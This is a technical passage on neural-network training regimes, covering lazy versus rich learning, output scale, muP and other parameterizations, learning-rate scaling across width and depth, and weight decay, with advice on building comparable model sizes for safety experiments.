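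If a network of width 100 turns rich below $\alpha=0.1$, one of width 10,000 turns rich only below 0.01. A fixed scale of 0.03 then gives rich training at the first width and lazy training at the second. In earlier work at a fixed scale, Geiger and colleagues had found that the test error of an average over several networks was lowest at a finite width and rose beyond it. They later attributed the rise to the wider networks having become lazy.

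In the demonstration by Simon and colleagues, the factor $\alpha/n$ already includes the correction for width. So their values of $\alpha$, 0.1 and 30, correspond to values of $\alpha\sqrt n$ in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, and lie on either side of 1.

Neither regime is better on every task. In these experiments, fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime, while a convolutional network did better in the rich regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Good test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has learned features.

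### The learning rate at each scale

Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ works at the lazy end but fails badly at the rich end, as the last column of the table shows. Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the learning rate is below two divided by the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight network this limit is $1/(\alpha^2+\alpha)$. For large $\alpha$ it falls as $1/\alpha^2$, as the rule assumes. For small $\alpha$ it rises only as $1/\alpha$, because the weights must grow a lot, which makes the loss more sharply curved.

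Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 at scale 1, a tenth of the limit. At scale 0.01 the square rule would raise it to 500, and training would diverge. Chizat and colleagues saw this kind of divergence when they trained an image network with the square rule and a fixed base rate. The loss diverged at every scale they tried below one. Leaving the rate at 0.05 at scale 0.01 would be safe but slow, because the output would take about 4,600 steps to reach half its target, compared with 5 or 6 at scale 1. At scale 100 the same rate would be 500 times too large.

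Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, mapped the whole range. They used muP, so that width did not affect the richness, and varied the output scale from 100,000 down to 0.00001 in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks for images. At each scale they started from an enormous learning rate and lowered it until training converged. The best learning rate went as

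$$\eta\propto\begin{cases}\alpha^{-2} & \text{lazy end},\\ \alpha^{-2/L} & \text{rich end},\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the number of weight matrices in a feed-forward network. Lowering $\alpha$ by a factor of 100 thus calls for a learning rate 10,000 times larger at the lazy end. At the rich end the factor is 100 for two weight matrices and only about 6 for five.

The learning rate can also be too small. A very rich network starts on a plateau, and to leave it within $T$ steps it needs a learning rate of at least about $1/(\alpha T)$. In networks with $L>2$ weight matrices, this minimum rises faster than the stable maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks, and the two meet at $1/\alpha\approx T^{L/(L-2)}$, ignoring constants. For 1,000 steps, this is 100,000 with five weight matrices but only about 5,600 with ten. When $1/\alpha$ is larger than this, no learning rate trains the network within $T$ steps,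 and the loss stays flat.

Atanasov and colleagues found that the last hidden layer was aligning with the task during the first plateau, well before the loss fell. With enough training, accuracy rose as the scale shrank and then levelled off. The smallest scales did worse only in shorter runs. At the end of training, rich networks trained at different scales gave nearly the same outputs on held-out images, and so did lazy networks, but the outputs of rich and lazy networks differed substantially. Under these conditions, choosing $\alpha$ on the right side of the crossover matters more than choosing its exact value.

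The networks were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch, and saw fresh data at every step. With cross-entropy loss, lazy networks trained at learning rates between the stable limit and a much higher one went through a "catapult", in which the loss rose sharply and then fell again in a flatter region of weight space. After a catapult, a network may no longer have its initial kernel, whatever its output scale. Researchers who use cross-entropy or the Adam optimizer should measure richness rather than infer it from $\alpha$.

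### Making the early layers learn faster

Networks with the same overall initial scale can divide it differently among their layers. In linear networks, a large imbalance in either direction usually makes training lazy. Kunin and colleagues showed that the direction matters in ReLU networks, where small input weights with large output weights can speed up rich learning.

Suppose a hidden unit has input weights of length $\lVert w\rVert$ and output weight $a$. A gradient step changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $a$, so the angle $w$ can turn is proportional to $a/\lVert w\rVert$. If both are 1, this ratio is 1. If $a=10$ and $\lVert w\rVert=0.1$, the unit's contribution to the output has the same size, but the ratio is 100. If $a=0.1$ and $\lVert w\rVert=10$, the ratio is 0.01 and the direction of $w$ barely changes.

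In a linear network, this quick turning leaves the tangent kernel almost unchanged. But a ReLU unit is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary, and this boundary turns with $w$. As the boundary moves past data points, the unit switches on for some examples and off for others, which changes the kernel. The network can therefore learn features quickly even though its weights move only a short distance. With large input weights and small output weights, the boundaries stay in place, and training only adjusts how much each unit contributes. If there are too few units to fit the data this way, a delayed rich regime follows, as in narrow linear networks.

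Kunin and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer network trained to imitate a smaller one on 100-dimensional inputs. Test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the output weights were relatively large. They then shrank or enlarged the first layer's initial weights in four more realistic settings. When the network had no normalization layers, they rescaled the last layer in the opposite direction to keep the initial output unchanged.

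In a deep network, these changes raised or lowered the early movement of the tangent kernel, which coincided with units switching on and off for different inputs. In image classifiers, a faster first layer produced filters that looked more like edge detectors, and a slower one produced fewer such filters. On an artificial hierarchical task, networks with a faster first layer needed fewer examples. The fourth setting was a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, a standard case of grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Shrinking only the initial embedding, the table that turns input symbols into vectors, made the network generalize much sooner, although the embedding held less than 6% of the parameters.

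The theory behind these results covers only two-layer networks trained with very small steps, so the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. The grokking result is still a warning for anyone comparing two codebases, because a different default initialization for the embedding alone can delay generalization past the end of a training run.

### Memorizing or composing in transformers

In transformers, the size of the initial weights can also affect which kind of solution the network learns. Suppose each training example gives a number and two operations, such as "add 5" and "subtract 2", and the correct answer applies both. A network can learn each operation and combine them, or it can memorize a separate rule for every pair. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the first gives the right answer for a pair that never occurred in training. According to *Initialization is Critical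 to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), transformers with small initial weights tend to learn the separate operations, while those with large initial weights tend to memorize the pairs.

The size of the initial weights can affect tests of whether a small model extends a bad behaviour to new situations. If the behaviour depends on combining two things the model learned separately, a model with large initial weights may not extend it, because it memorized its training cases. The same model with smaller initial weights might extend it, and the difference would not show in the training loss.

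### When a smaller scale stops helping

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that shrinking the output scale too far hurts networks that see the same training images repeatedly, even with enough training. They trained four standard image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, at many output scales and learning rates. For a fair comparison, they counted only settings that reached 99% training accuracy. Every network did best at an intermediate scale. In one, the best accuracy on new images across the learning rates tested was 53.57% at the default scale of 1 and 59.76% at a scale of 1/16, and it fell again at smaller scales.

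Their explanation is for a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes of noisy points. Training has two phases. In the first, the output is close to zero and the hidden units mostly turn without growing. Each useful unit turns towards the average of the training examples in one class. Smaller initial weights make this phase last longer and bring the units closer to that average. The remaining angle shrinks as the square root of the initial scale, so weights 100 times smaller leave an angle ten times smaller. In the second phase, the loss falls and the units grow but barely turn.

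However, the average of a limited training set is not the true centre of the class. Suppose noise has put it 20 degrees from the best direction. A network with very small initial weights might end within 2 degrees of the training average, and so between 18 and 22 degrees from the best direction. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. A network with larger initial weights might end anywhere within 20 degrees of the average, so it could reach the best direction, but it could also overfit and end as far as 40 degrees from it. The expected error is lowest at an intermediate weight size.

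With plentiful data, the training average approaches the true centre, over-alignment disappears, and the best initial scale goes to zero. This would explain why Atanasov and colleagues, who never repeated an example, saw no penalty for very rich training. The theory predicts that the best output scale falls at least as fast as one over the product of the width and the square of the number of training examples. Measurements in simple five-layer convolutional networks followed this prediction closely. The proof assumes that examples of the same class all point in broadly similar directions, and it doesn't cover stochastic or adaptive optimizers or data augmentation. The formula is therefore a starting guess for other networks. Small safety experiments often reuse a few thousand examples many times, so the penalty should appear in them.

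### Sweeping richness

A sweep that varies only the output scale mixes the effects of richness with those of a badly chosen learning rate. The following procedure avoids this for networks trained with SGD.

1. Fix the parameterization first. Under muP, use the same values of $\alpha$ at every width. Under the NTK parameterization, divide each value by $\sqrt n$. Karkada advises against rescaling a network in the standard parameterization, because its outputs explode as the width grows.
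2. Centre the output, at least for scales above one, and keep the correction in place at test time.
3. Choose scales at equal ratios, for example 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and add values a factor of two apart wherever the behaviour changes. The optimum at 1/16 that Yeom and colleagues found lies between two values of the coarse grid.
4. At each scale, find the largest learning rate at which training converges, working down from one that diverges. Use $\alpha^{-2}$ on the lazy side and $\alpha^{-2/L}$ on the rich side to decide where to begin. Then train at that rate and at two or three lower ones.
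5. Compare networks at the same training loss, with several seeds for each setting. Allow the rich networks more steps, roughly in proportion to $1/(\alpha\eta)$.
6. Record the change in the tangent kernel or the hidden activations next to the behaviour under study, so that each run carries its own evidence of richness.

Some settings will never reach the common training loss, and the results should list them as untrained. Very rich networks may still be on their first plateau, and very lazy ones may be unable to fit the data in any reasonable time. The widened image network that Chizat and colleagues trained at a scale of ten million reached only 61.0% accuracy on its own training set, compared with 99.9% at the normal scale. They attribute this to a badly conditioned kernel, which makes the network learn some patterns far more slowly than others. If such a network lacks a bad behaviour,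 the most likely reason is that it has not learned the task.

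## Choosing how weights and learning rates change with width

At a fixed width, the output scale and the learning rate determine how rich training is. Widening the network changes the richness unless both settings change with width in the right proportion. A short calculation gives this proportion for a network with one hidden layer.

### The two limits

Put one power of the width $n$ in front of the sum over hidden units and another in front of the learning rate:

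$$f(x)=n^{-a}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \text{learning rate}=\eta\,n^{-c}.$$

All weights start at order one with random signs. The sum therefore starts at about $\sqrt n$ and the output at about $n^{1/2-a}$, so $a$ must be at least $1/2$ to keep the initial output from growing with width.

A gradient step on one example moves the weights into hidden unit $i$ by

$$\Delta u_i=-\eta\,n^{-a-c}\,\mathcal L'\,v_i\,\phi'(u_i\cdot x)\,x,$$

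which has size $n^{-a-c}$. The resulting change in the output is

$$\Delta f\approx-\eta\,n^{-2a-c}\,\mathcal L'\,\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^2\,\phi'(u_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Every term in the sum is a square, so the terms don't cancel and the sum is about $n$. The output weights $v_i$ also move, which adds a change of the same order, so the output changes by about $n^{1-2a-c}$ in total. For this change to be of order one at every width, $c$ must equal $1-2a$, and each hidden weight then moves by about $n^{a-1}$.

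The two networks compared earlier are the cases $a=1/2$, where the hidden weights move by $1/\sqrt n$, and $a=1$, where they move by order one. If $a$ were larger than 1, they would move more as width increased.

| Prefactor | Learning rate | Movement at width 256 | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n$ | constant | 6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| $1/n^{3/4}$ | $\propto\sqrt n$ | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
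| $1/n$ | $\propto n$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages leave out constants that depend on the task and the output scale. Under the first rule, an output scale of 0.1 makes the movement ten times larger, to about 63% at width 256 and 4% at width 65,536. The same recipe therefore gives rich training in the small model and nearly lazy training in the large one.

Karkada arrived at the same one-parameter family for a three-layer linear network by counting degrees of freedom. Each layer has a multiplier, an initial weight size and a size of activation change, which makes nine quantities to choose. He requires that the output change by order one, that every layer's change help to reduce the loss, and that no layer's own weights be effectively frozen. These requirements impose six conditions, and fixing the initial size of the two hidden layers' activations imposes two more. The one remaining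 degree of freedom is the richness.

In the infinite-width limit, every rule in this family is lazy except the one at the rich end. That classification can mislead at practical widths, because under the middle rule in the table, movement falls to 1% only at a width of 100 million.

The last rule, at the rich end, preserves whatever richness the small model had, so a nearly lazy small model becomes a nearly lazy large one. The experimenter therefore still has to choose the output scale at the starting width. Suppose a network of width 256 has a prefactor of $1/16$ and a learning rate of 1, so that its hidden weights move by 6%. These values fit both the first rule and the last. At width 65,536, the first rule gives a prefactor of $1/256$ and movement of 0.4%. The last rule divides the prefactor by 256, to $1/4096$, and multiplies the learning rate by 256, which keeps the movement at 6%.

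### Sorting all the scalings

Yang and Hu extended this kind of calculation to any number of layers. They give weight matrix $l$ a fixed multiplier $n^{-a_l}$ and trainable weights with initial variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and set the learning rate to $\eta n^{-c}$, so a scaling is a list of exponents. Every list leads to either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, as described earlier, unless it makes training blow up or stall. They also proved that the network's output starts at exactly zero in every feature-learning limit, which matches the initial output of $n^{-1/2}$ at $a=1$ above. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the division between kernel and feature-learning limits to Adam and similar optimizers, for which a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel regime.

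Two different lists of multipliers, initial weight scales and learning rates can describe the same training run. If a multiplier is halved and the weights it multiplies are doubled, the network computes the same function. But the gradient on those weights halves, and so does the effect of changing them by a given amount, so plain SGD needs a learning rate four times larger to train identically. Adam needs a rate only twice as large, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which keeps the step about as large as the learning rate whatever the gradient's size.

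*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to compare the common scalings. Standard and NTK parameterization are two ways of writing the same network at initialization, as are muP and the mean-field scaling. The two pairs differ only in the output layer, which starts smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$ under muP. Comparing two codebases therefore requires the product of the multiplier and the initial weight size in each layer, because either number alone can be misleading.

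Yang and Hu's definition of a feature-learning limit requires only that the last hidden layer change by order one. Other layers may hardly train, and a researcher who looks for a feature in one of them will find little more than the random initialization. Under muP, every layer's own update changes its activations by as much as stability allows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that the updates are "maximal" because lowering a layer's exponent $a_l$ any further would make the activations, or their changes during training, blow up.

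### A separate rule for each layer

The exponents in muP follow from the difference in how random sums and aligned sums grow with width. At initialization the weights are independent of the activations, so a hidden unit sums $n$ products with random signs, and the usual weight variance of $1/n$ keeps the sum at order one.

Training updates behave differently because gradient descent computes each one from the activations, so the products of update and activation mostly have the same sign. Their total is about $n$ times the size of an update, so each update has to be of size $1/n$ to keep the total from growing with width. With Adam, that means a learning rate proportional to $1/n$.

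Each unit in the input layer sums one term per input entry. The number of entries does not depend on $n$, so the layer's learning rate can stay constant. In a language model, this layer is the embedding, which selects one row of a table for each token.

The output layer needs a learning rate of $1/n$ for the same reason as the hidden layers, but it also needs initial weights smaller than the standard size of $1/\sqrt n$. The gradients that train the hidden layers pass back through the output weights, so the last hidden activations move in a direction aligned with those weights. With standard-size weights, an order-one change in each activation would therefore change the output by about $n\times1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$. Initial weights of size $1/n$, or variance $1/n^2$, keep the change at order one.

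The table gives the scalings for Adam. An entry of 1 means the quantity does not depend on width, and every entry also has a constant to tune. The standard and muP rows follow *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026), and the NTK rows follow Everett and colleagues.

| Scaling | Layer | Initial variance | Multiplier | Adam learning rate |
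|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Input | 1 | 1 | $1/n$ |
| | Hidden | $1/n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| | Output | $1/n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| NTK | Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden | 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| | Output | 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| muP | Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden | $1/n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| | Output | $1/n^2$ | 1 | $1/n$ |

The NTK rows show the largest stable learning rates that Everett and colleagues derive, and at these rates the hidden activations move by order one. The lazy limit needs a lower hidden rate of $1/n$. The multiplier then reduces each update to $1/n^{3/2}$, and the aligned sum over $n$ terms moves the activations by only $1/\sqrt n$. Readers therefore can't tell from "we used the NTK parameterization" alone whether the network was lazy.

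The standard rows also differ from the earlier result for SGD, where a learning rate of $1/n$ leads to the lazy regime. With Adam at the same rate, the hidden layers keep learning at any width, but Haas and colleagues point out that the input layer trains more and more slowly and the outputs grow as width increases.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose an experimenter has tuned a model of width 256 with Adam and wants one sixteen times wider.

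| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 under muP |
|---|---|---|
| Input learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Output learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Hidden weights, initial standard deviation | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Output weights, initial standard deviation | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |

Initializing weights with variance one over fan-in shrinks the hidden weights fourfold, as muP requires. It would also shrink the output weights fourfold, to 0.0156, but muP requires a sixteenfold reduction.

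A rough bound shows why the hidden-layer learning rate has to fall as width grows. If all activations have size one and all weight updates push a hidden unit in the same direction, one step at width 256 with a learning rate of 0.001 changes the unit by $256\times0.001\approx0.26$. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by 4.1, several times the unit's own value. Lowering the rate to 0.0000625 brings the change back to 0.26.

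Biases and the gains of normalization layers keep the same learning rates as width grows, because they don't sum over the width. In a transformer, muP also divides attention scores by the head size instead of its square root, but this makes no difference between the two models if the wider one has more heads of the same size. Weight decay needs a separate correction.

The conversion table of Lavie and colleagues gives a second way to write the output layer, which leaves the initial output weights and their learning rate unchanged and divides the layer's result by 16. With Adam, the two versions are equivalent. Combining them by mistake would make the initial output 16 times too small and the final layer learn 16 times too slowly.

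These rates apply only to Adam. With plain SGD and the same initial weights, this change in width would multiply the input learning rate by 16, leave the hidden rate unchanged and divide the output rate by 16, because the size of the gradients also changes with width.

A width of 256 may be too small to start from. Lavie and colleagues report that at a width of about 500, the small model's best settings are often close to their infinite-width values. A learning rate tuned on a narrower model can be a poor choice for a wider one, even if it is converted correctly.

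### Learning-rate transfer

muP is useful in practice because a learning rate tuned on a small model stays close to the best one for a large model, once the table's factors have been applied. The usual explanation was that training under muP converges to a well-defined limit as width grows, so the best learning rate should converge too. This was an intuition supported by experiments until Hayou (2026) proved it for deep linear networks in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*.

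Hayou defines transfer as the best learning rate converging to a constant above zero as the width goes to infinity, which excludes the case where the best rate keeps shrinking toward zero. Hayou studies a network with $L$ trainable hidden matrices between a fixed random input layer and a fixed random output layer, trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error.

After one step, the output of a network with $L$ trainable matrices is a polynomial of degree $L$ in the learning rate $\eta$. Under muP, as the width $n$ grows, the coefficient of $\eta$ converges to a constant, while the coefficient of $\eta^k$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. In the infinite-width limit, the output is therefore linear in $\eta$ and the loss is quadratic, with a minimum that has a formula. With a single training example, inputs of average squared size one and a correct answer $y$, each trainable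 matrix contributes $\eta y$ to the output. The total is $L\eta y$, which equals $y$ when $\eta=1/L$, so this is the best rate for a single step. At finite width, the best rate differs from this limit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Under the standard parameterization, the larger output weights increase the coefficients, so the best learning rate goes to zero as the width $n$ grows. In Hayou's experiments, it shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Under the NTK parameterization, the best learning rate goes to infinity as the width grows.

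After two or more steps, the higher powers of $\eta$ no longer vanish. Hayou shows that the coefficients still converge, so the loss converges to a fixed function of $\eta$. If that function has a single lowest point, the best learning rate converges to it. This result holds for any fixed number of steps, but Hayou doesn't give a formula for the limit or a convergence speed. The speed matters because transfer is only useful if the best learning rate has nearly converged at a width that takes little compute to train.

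The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, Adam or cross-entropy, and it concerns only the training loss. In small experiments on artificial data, Hayou found learning rate transfer in ReLU networks of 3, 9 and 27 layers trained with Adam. The range of nearly optimal rates also widened during training, so after 100 steps a rate only had to be the right order of magnitude to be nearly optimal.

### Standard parameterization with a large learning rate

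The earlier cross-entropy result from Haas and colleagues rules out a simple split between muP and the standard parameterization. For a deep network trained with SGD, their exponents predict the following effects in each layer when the width increases sixteenfold.

| Scaling rule | Learning rate | First-layer movement | Movement in later hidden layers | Size of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate $\propto1/n$ | 16 times smaller | 64 times smaller | 4 times smaller | unchanged |
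| Standard, rate $\propto1/\sqrt n$, cross-entropy | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | unchanged | 4 times larger |
| muP | set per layer | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The rule in the second row works only with cross-entropy, and even then it isn't equivalent to muP. A researcher who probed networks of both widths would find similar feature learning in the later layers, but weaker feature learning in the first layer of the wider network. The outputs also grow with width, which makes a classifier more confident. This matters if a safety test counts how often a model's confidence passes some threshold. Haas and colleagues suggest that it may also partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident.

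They tested these predictions on fully connected networks up to width 16,384, trained on images and artificial data, and on language models up to width 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ in deep networks, and the best rate usually followed it. With squared error, both fell roughly as $1/n$. The theory also implies that the choice of loss should matter much less under muP. In eight-layer image classifiers, cross-entropy indeed outperformed squared error by more under the standard parameterization than under muP.

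With Adam, the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/n$ in deep fully connected networks, but only as about $1/\sqrt n$ in transformers. Removing the trainable gains from the transformers' normalization layers brought the scaling closer to $1/n$. Those gains, like the input layer, benefit from a rate that doesn't shrink with width, whereas the hidden layers need one that does, so the best single rate for all of them is a compromise.

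Everett and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can become noticeable only past a certain model size. Haas and colleagues still recommend muP's learning rates for scaling up width, despite their positive result for the standard parameterization.

### The dispute over the output layer

If the shared learning rate is the problem, one remedy is to keep the standard initialization and give each layer its own learning rate. Everett and colleagues tested this at a larger scale than anyone had before, training tens of thousands of transformer language models with combinations of four parameterizations and three optimizers. Each model had eight blocks and one of fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384, so model sizes ranged from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters.

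All four parameterizations allowed learning-rate transfer once each layer had a suitable rate. With Adam, the best combination was the standard initialization with a constant rate for the embedding and a rate of $1/n$ for the hidden and output layers. This combination outperformed muP, which differs only in having smaller initial output weights. Performance also improved substantially when the researchers tuned a separate constant for each layer type on small models and reused these constants on the largest ones.

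If the argument for muP's small output weights is right, the outputs of this combination should blow up. That argument assumes that the hidden activations move in line with the initial output weights, which Everett and colleagues questioned. If the alignment is weak, the larger output weights do no harm. They measured alignment on a scale from 0.5, where weights and activations are independent, to 1, where they are fully aligned. In the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 under muP and the mean-field scaling, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard and NTK parameterizations. It also changed a great deal during training.

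Haas and colleagues disagree with this explanation. They object that the measurement mixed the effect of the initial weights with that of the updates, because it used total weights and total activations. When they measured the two effects separately over about 2,000 batches, alignment declined during training but depended very little on width. They argue that the outputs do grow with width, but that training with cross-entropy loss still works.

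The two explanations predict different failures. If Haas and colleagues are right, the combination should work poorly in some settings even though it works well for language models. They found that its best learning rate fell with width on two standard image datasets and on artificial data, so the learning rate did not transfer across widths. This favours their account, although they could not fully explain the failure.

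Full alignment may still be the wrong assumption for some architectures. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studied a transformer variant with normalized weights and activations and found that the usual muP assumptions did not hold. A rule derived from partial alignment transferred across widths somewhat better than muP.

### The embedding learning rate

Kalra and Barkeshli studied which part of muP accounts for its benefits in ordinary transformers trained with AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use. They list four ways muP differs from the standard parameterization: the embedding's learning rate, the initial output weights, the learning rate of the normalization gains, and the scaling of attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations of these changes on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048, training each model for 10,000 steps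 of about a million tokens per step.

They judged each combination by how well a simple formula fitted the loss across widths and learning rates, by whether errors in the chosen learning rate raised the loss more or less as the model grew, and by the loss extrapolated to infinite width. The standard parameterization came close to muP on the last two measures, but the formula's error was about three times as large for it as for muP, because training was unstable near the best learning rate.

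Changing only the embedding learning rate, from $1/n$ to constant, made the standard parameterization match muP on all three. Changing muP's embedding rate from constant to $1/n$ caused the same instabilities in muP. In the earlier example of moving to width 4,096, a shared rate of 0.0000625 would train the embedding 16 times more slowly than muP does.

The early part of training mattered most. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding learning rate partway through a muP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and earlier changes produced larger gaps. Raising the rate early in a standard run removed the instabilities. It is odd that training a layer too slowly destabilizes a network, and they don't have a full explanation. Convolutional image classifiers showed the same pattern with their input layer.

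The size of the initial output weights made almost no difference, although in theory it separates the kernel limit from the feature-learning limit. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that learning-rate warmup, which starts training with small steps, compensates for the larger weights. They also note that the theory assumes a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity, whereas real runs have many more steps than units in a layer.

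The evidence comes from models of up to about a billion parameters, with one text dataset and one random seed per setting. All three measures concern the loss, so they don't show whether networks trained with the repaired standard parameterization learn the same features as networks trained with muP.

### A fitted learning rate

Some developers use one learning rate for all layers instead of layer-by-layer rules. They find the best rate at several model sizes, fit a curve and extrapolate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with muP on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a small part of the network. The paper's curve, fitted to models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, lowers the learning rate by about 40% for each tenfold increase in parameters.

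They then trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better results than muP at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on a broad English exam with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP. On a Chinese exam, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with muP. The muP settings came from a single 2-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 billion tokens, so they had to transfer to longer training as well as to larger models.

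Zhou and colleagues also searched for a separate best learning rate for each of four parts of the network, including the embedding, and gained almost nothing. This seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. The architecture may account for some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' models normalize the vectors that attention compares, and under the standard parameterization, attention scores blew up with width only without this normalization. The two groups also had different goals, since Zhou and colleagues wanted the lowest loss at each size and Kalra and Barkeshli wanted predictable behaviour across sizes.

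Their evidence on feature learning is weaker. They found that weight updates were about 0.2 in size in every layer, and inferred that all the layers learn features at comparable rates. But Adam makes updates similar in size by design. The same update also has a much larger effect in a layer that sums over thousands of aligned terms than in an embedding that looks up one row, so how much each layer has learned can only be measured from the activations.

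A developer who wants the best large model can reasonably prefer the fitted rate, but the models in a safety experiment's size ladder have to be comparable with one another. For squared error, muP is the safest choice among these rules, since the standard parameterization cannot use the large learning rates that preserve its hidden features. For a language model trained with AdamW and cross-entropy, the standard initialization with a constant embedding rate is also well supported. In both cases, the experimenter should sweep the learning rate at two or more widths. If the best value drifts after the conversion, either the code contains a mistake or the rule does not suit the architecture. A change in behaviour along the ladder may then come from the drift.

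## Adjusting for depth, optimizer, weight decay and length of training

The width rules keep hidden layers learning at the same rate when only the width changes. A larger model usually also has more layers and trains on more data, and its developers may use a different optimizer. Each of these differences can make some layers lazier, or make training unstable, even if every width multiplier is correct.

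### Depth

Transformers and most other very deep networks consist of residual blocks. Each block reads a running list of activations, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. If $h^\ell$ is the stream before block $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the function that the block computes, a network of depth $L$ applies

$$h^{\ell+1}=h^\ell+L^{-\gamma}F_\ell(h^\ell).$$

The width version of muP has no such factor, so $\gamma=0$. As with sums over width, the sum of the blocks' random initial outputs grows roughly as $\sqrt L$, while one step of aligned updates changes the residual stream in proportion to $L$. That change is eight times as large at 32 layers as at 4.

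Multiplying each block's output by $L^{-\gamma}$, where $L$ is the number of blocks and $\gamma$ is at least $1/2$, keeps the residual stream at order one at initialization. Each block should then contribute about $1/L$ of the stream's total change during training, which requires an Adam learning rate proportional to $L^{\gamma-1}$ inside the blocks. The two common choices are $\gamma = 1/2$, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, and $\gamma = 1$, with a learning rate that doesn't depend on depth.

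Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compare the two in a toy network of width one, where each block multiplies the stream by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Changing both weights changes the block's output by

$$L^{-\gamma}h\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2+\Delta w_1\Delta w_2).$$

The first two terms are the linear expansion that describes lazy training, and the third is what this expansion leaves out. The table shows how they change as depth grows from 2 to 128 layers.

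| Quantity | Factor $1/\sqrt L$ | Factor $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight | 8 times smaller | unchanged |
| Block's share of the stream's change | 64 times smaller | 64 times smaller |
| Third term relative to the first two | 8 times smaller | unchanged |

Under the $1/\sqrt L$ rule, the residual stream still changes by order one, so the network as a whole learns features. But each block becomes closer to a linear function of its own weights as depth grows. Dey and colleagues argue that only the $1/L$ rule, which they call CompleteP, keeps every layer out of this lazy regime.

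In tests on transformers of 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable across depths. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute relative to muP at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179 layers. The $1/\sqrt L$ rule did worse than muP at both depths. The savings are estimated from a curve fitted to only three model sizes, but the methods rank in the same order by loss.

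In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) got a different result. In their transformers, the best learning rate transferred across depth under both rules, and the largest model did slightly better with $1/\sqrt L$. Their models normalize the vectors that attention compares, but the learning rate still transferred without this normalization. They also noticed that one of Adam's constants in the published code did not follow the rule given by Dey and colleagues, who have since corrected the mistake.

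There are also theoretical arguments for each rule. Simon and colleagues say that the stream changes smoothly from layer to layer in the $1/L$ limit and diffuses in the $1/\sqrt L$ limit, like a particle pushed at random. They think it is unclear which limit is more important to study. Supporters of $1/\sqrt L$ argue that it lets different layers learn more diverse features.

For a size ladder, $1/L$ is the better default because the calculation about lazy blocks does not depend on the dispute over learning-rate transfer. But that calculation is about how the blocks depend on their weights, and these experiments did not compare the features that the two rules produce. A researcher can also fix the depth and vary the width, as Everett and colleagues did, but the result then provides little evidence about deeper models.

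### Weight decay sets the size of late updates

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual version of AdamW, a step multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight-decay coefficient, and then adds an update of size about $\eta$. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, the mean squared weight $\rho^2$ becomes

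$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\rho^2+\eta^2\approx\rho^2-2\eta\lambda\rho^2+\eta^2.$$

The weight size $\rho$ stops changing when $\rho^2=\eta/(2\lambda)$. Each update is then a fraction $\eta/\rho=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ of the weight it changes, so late in training the relative size of an update depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. Doubling the learning rate $\eta$ and halving the weight decay $\lambda$ leaves it the same.

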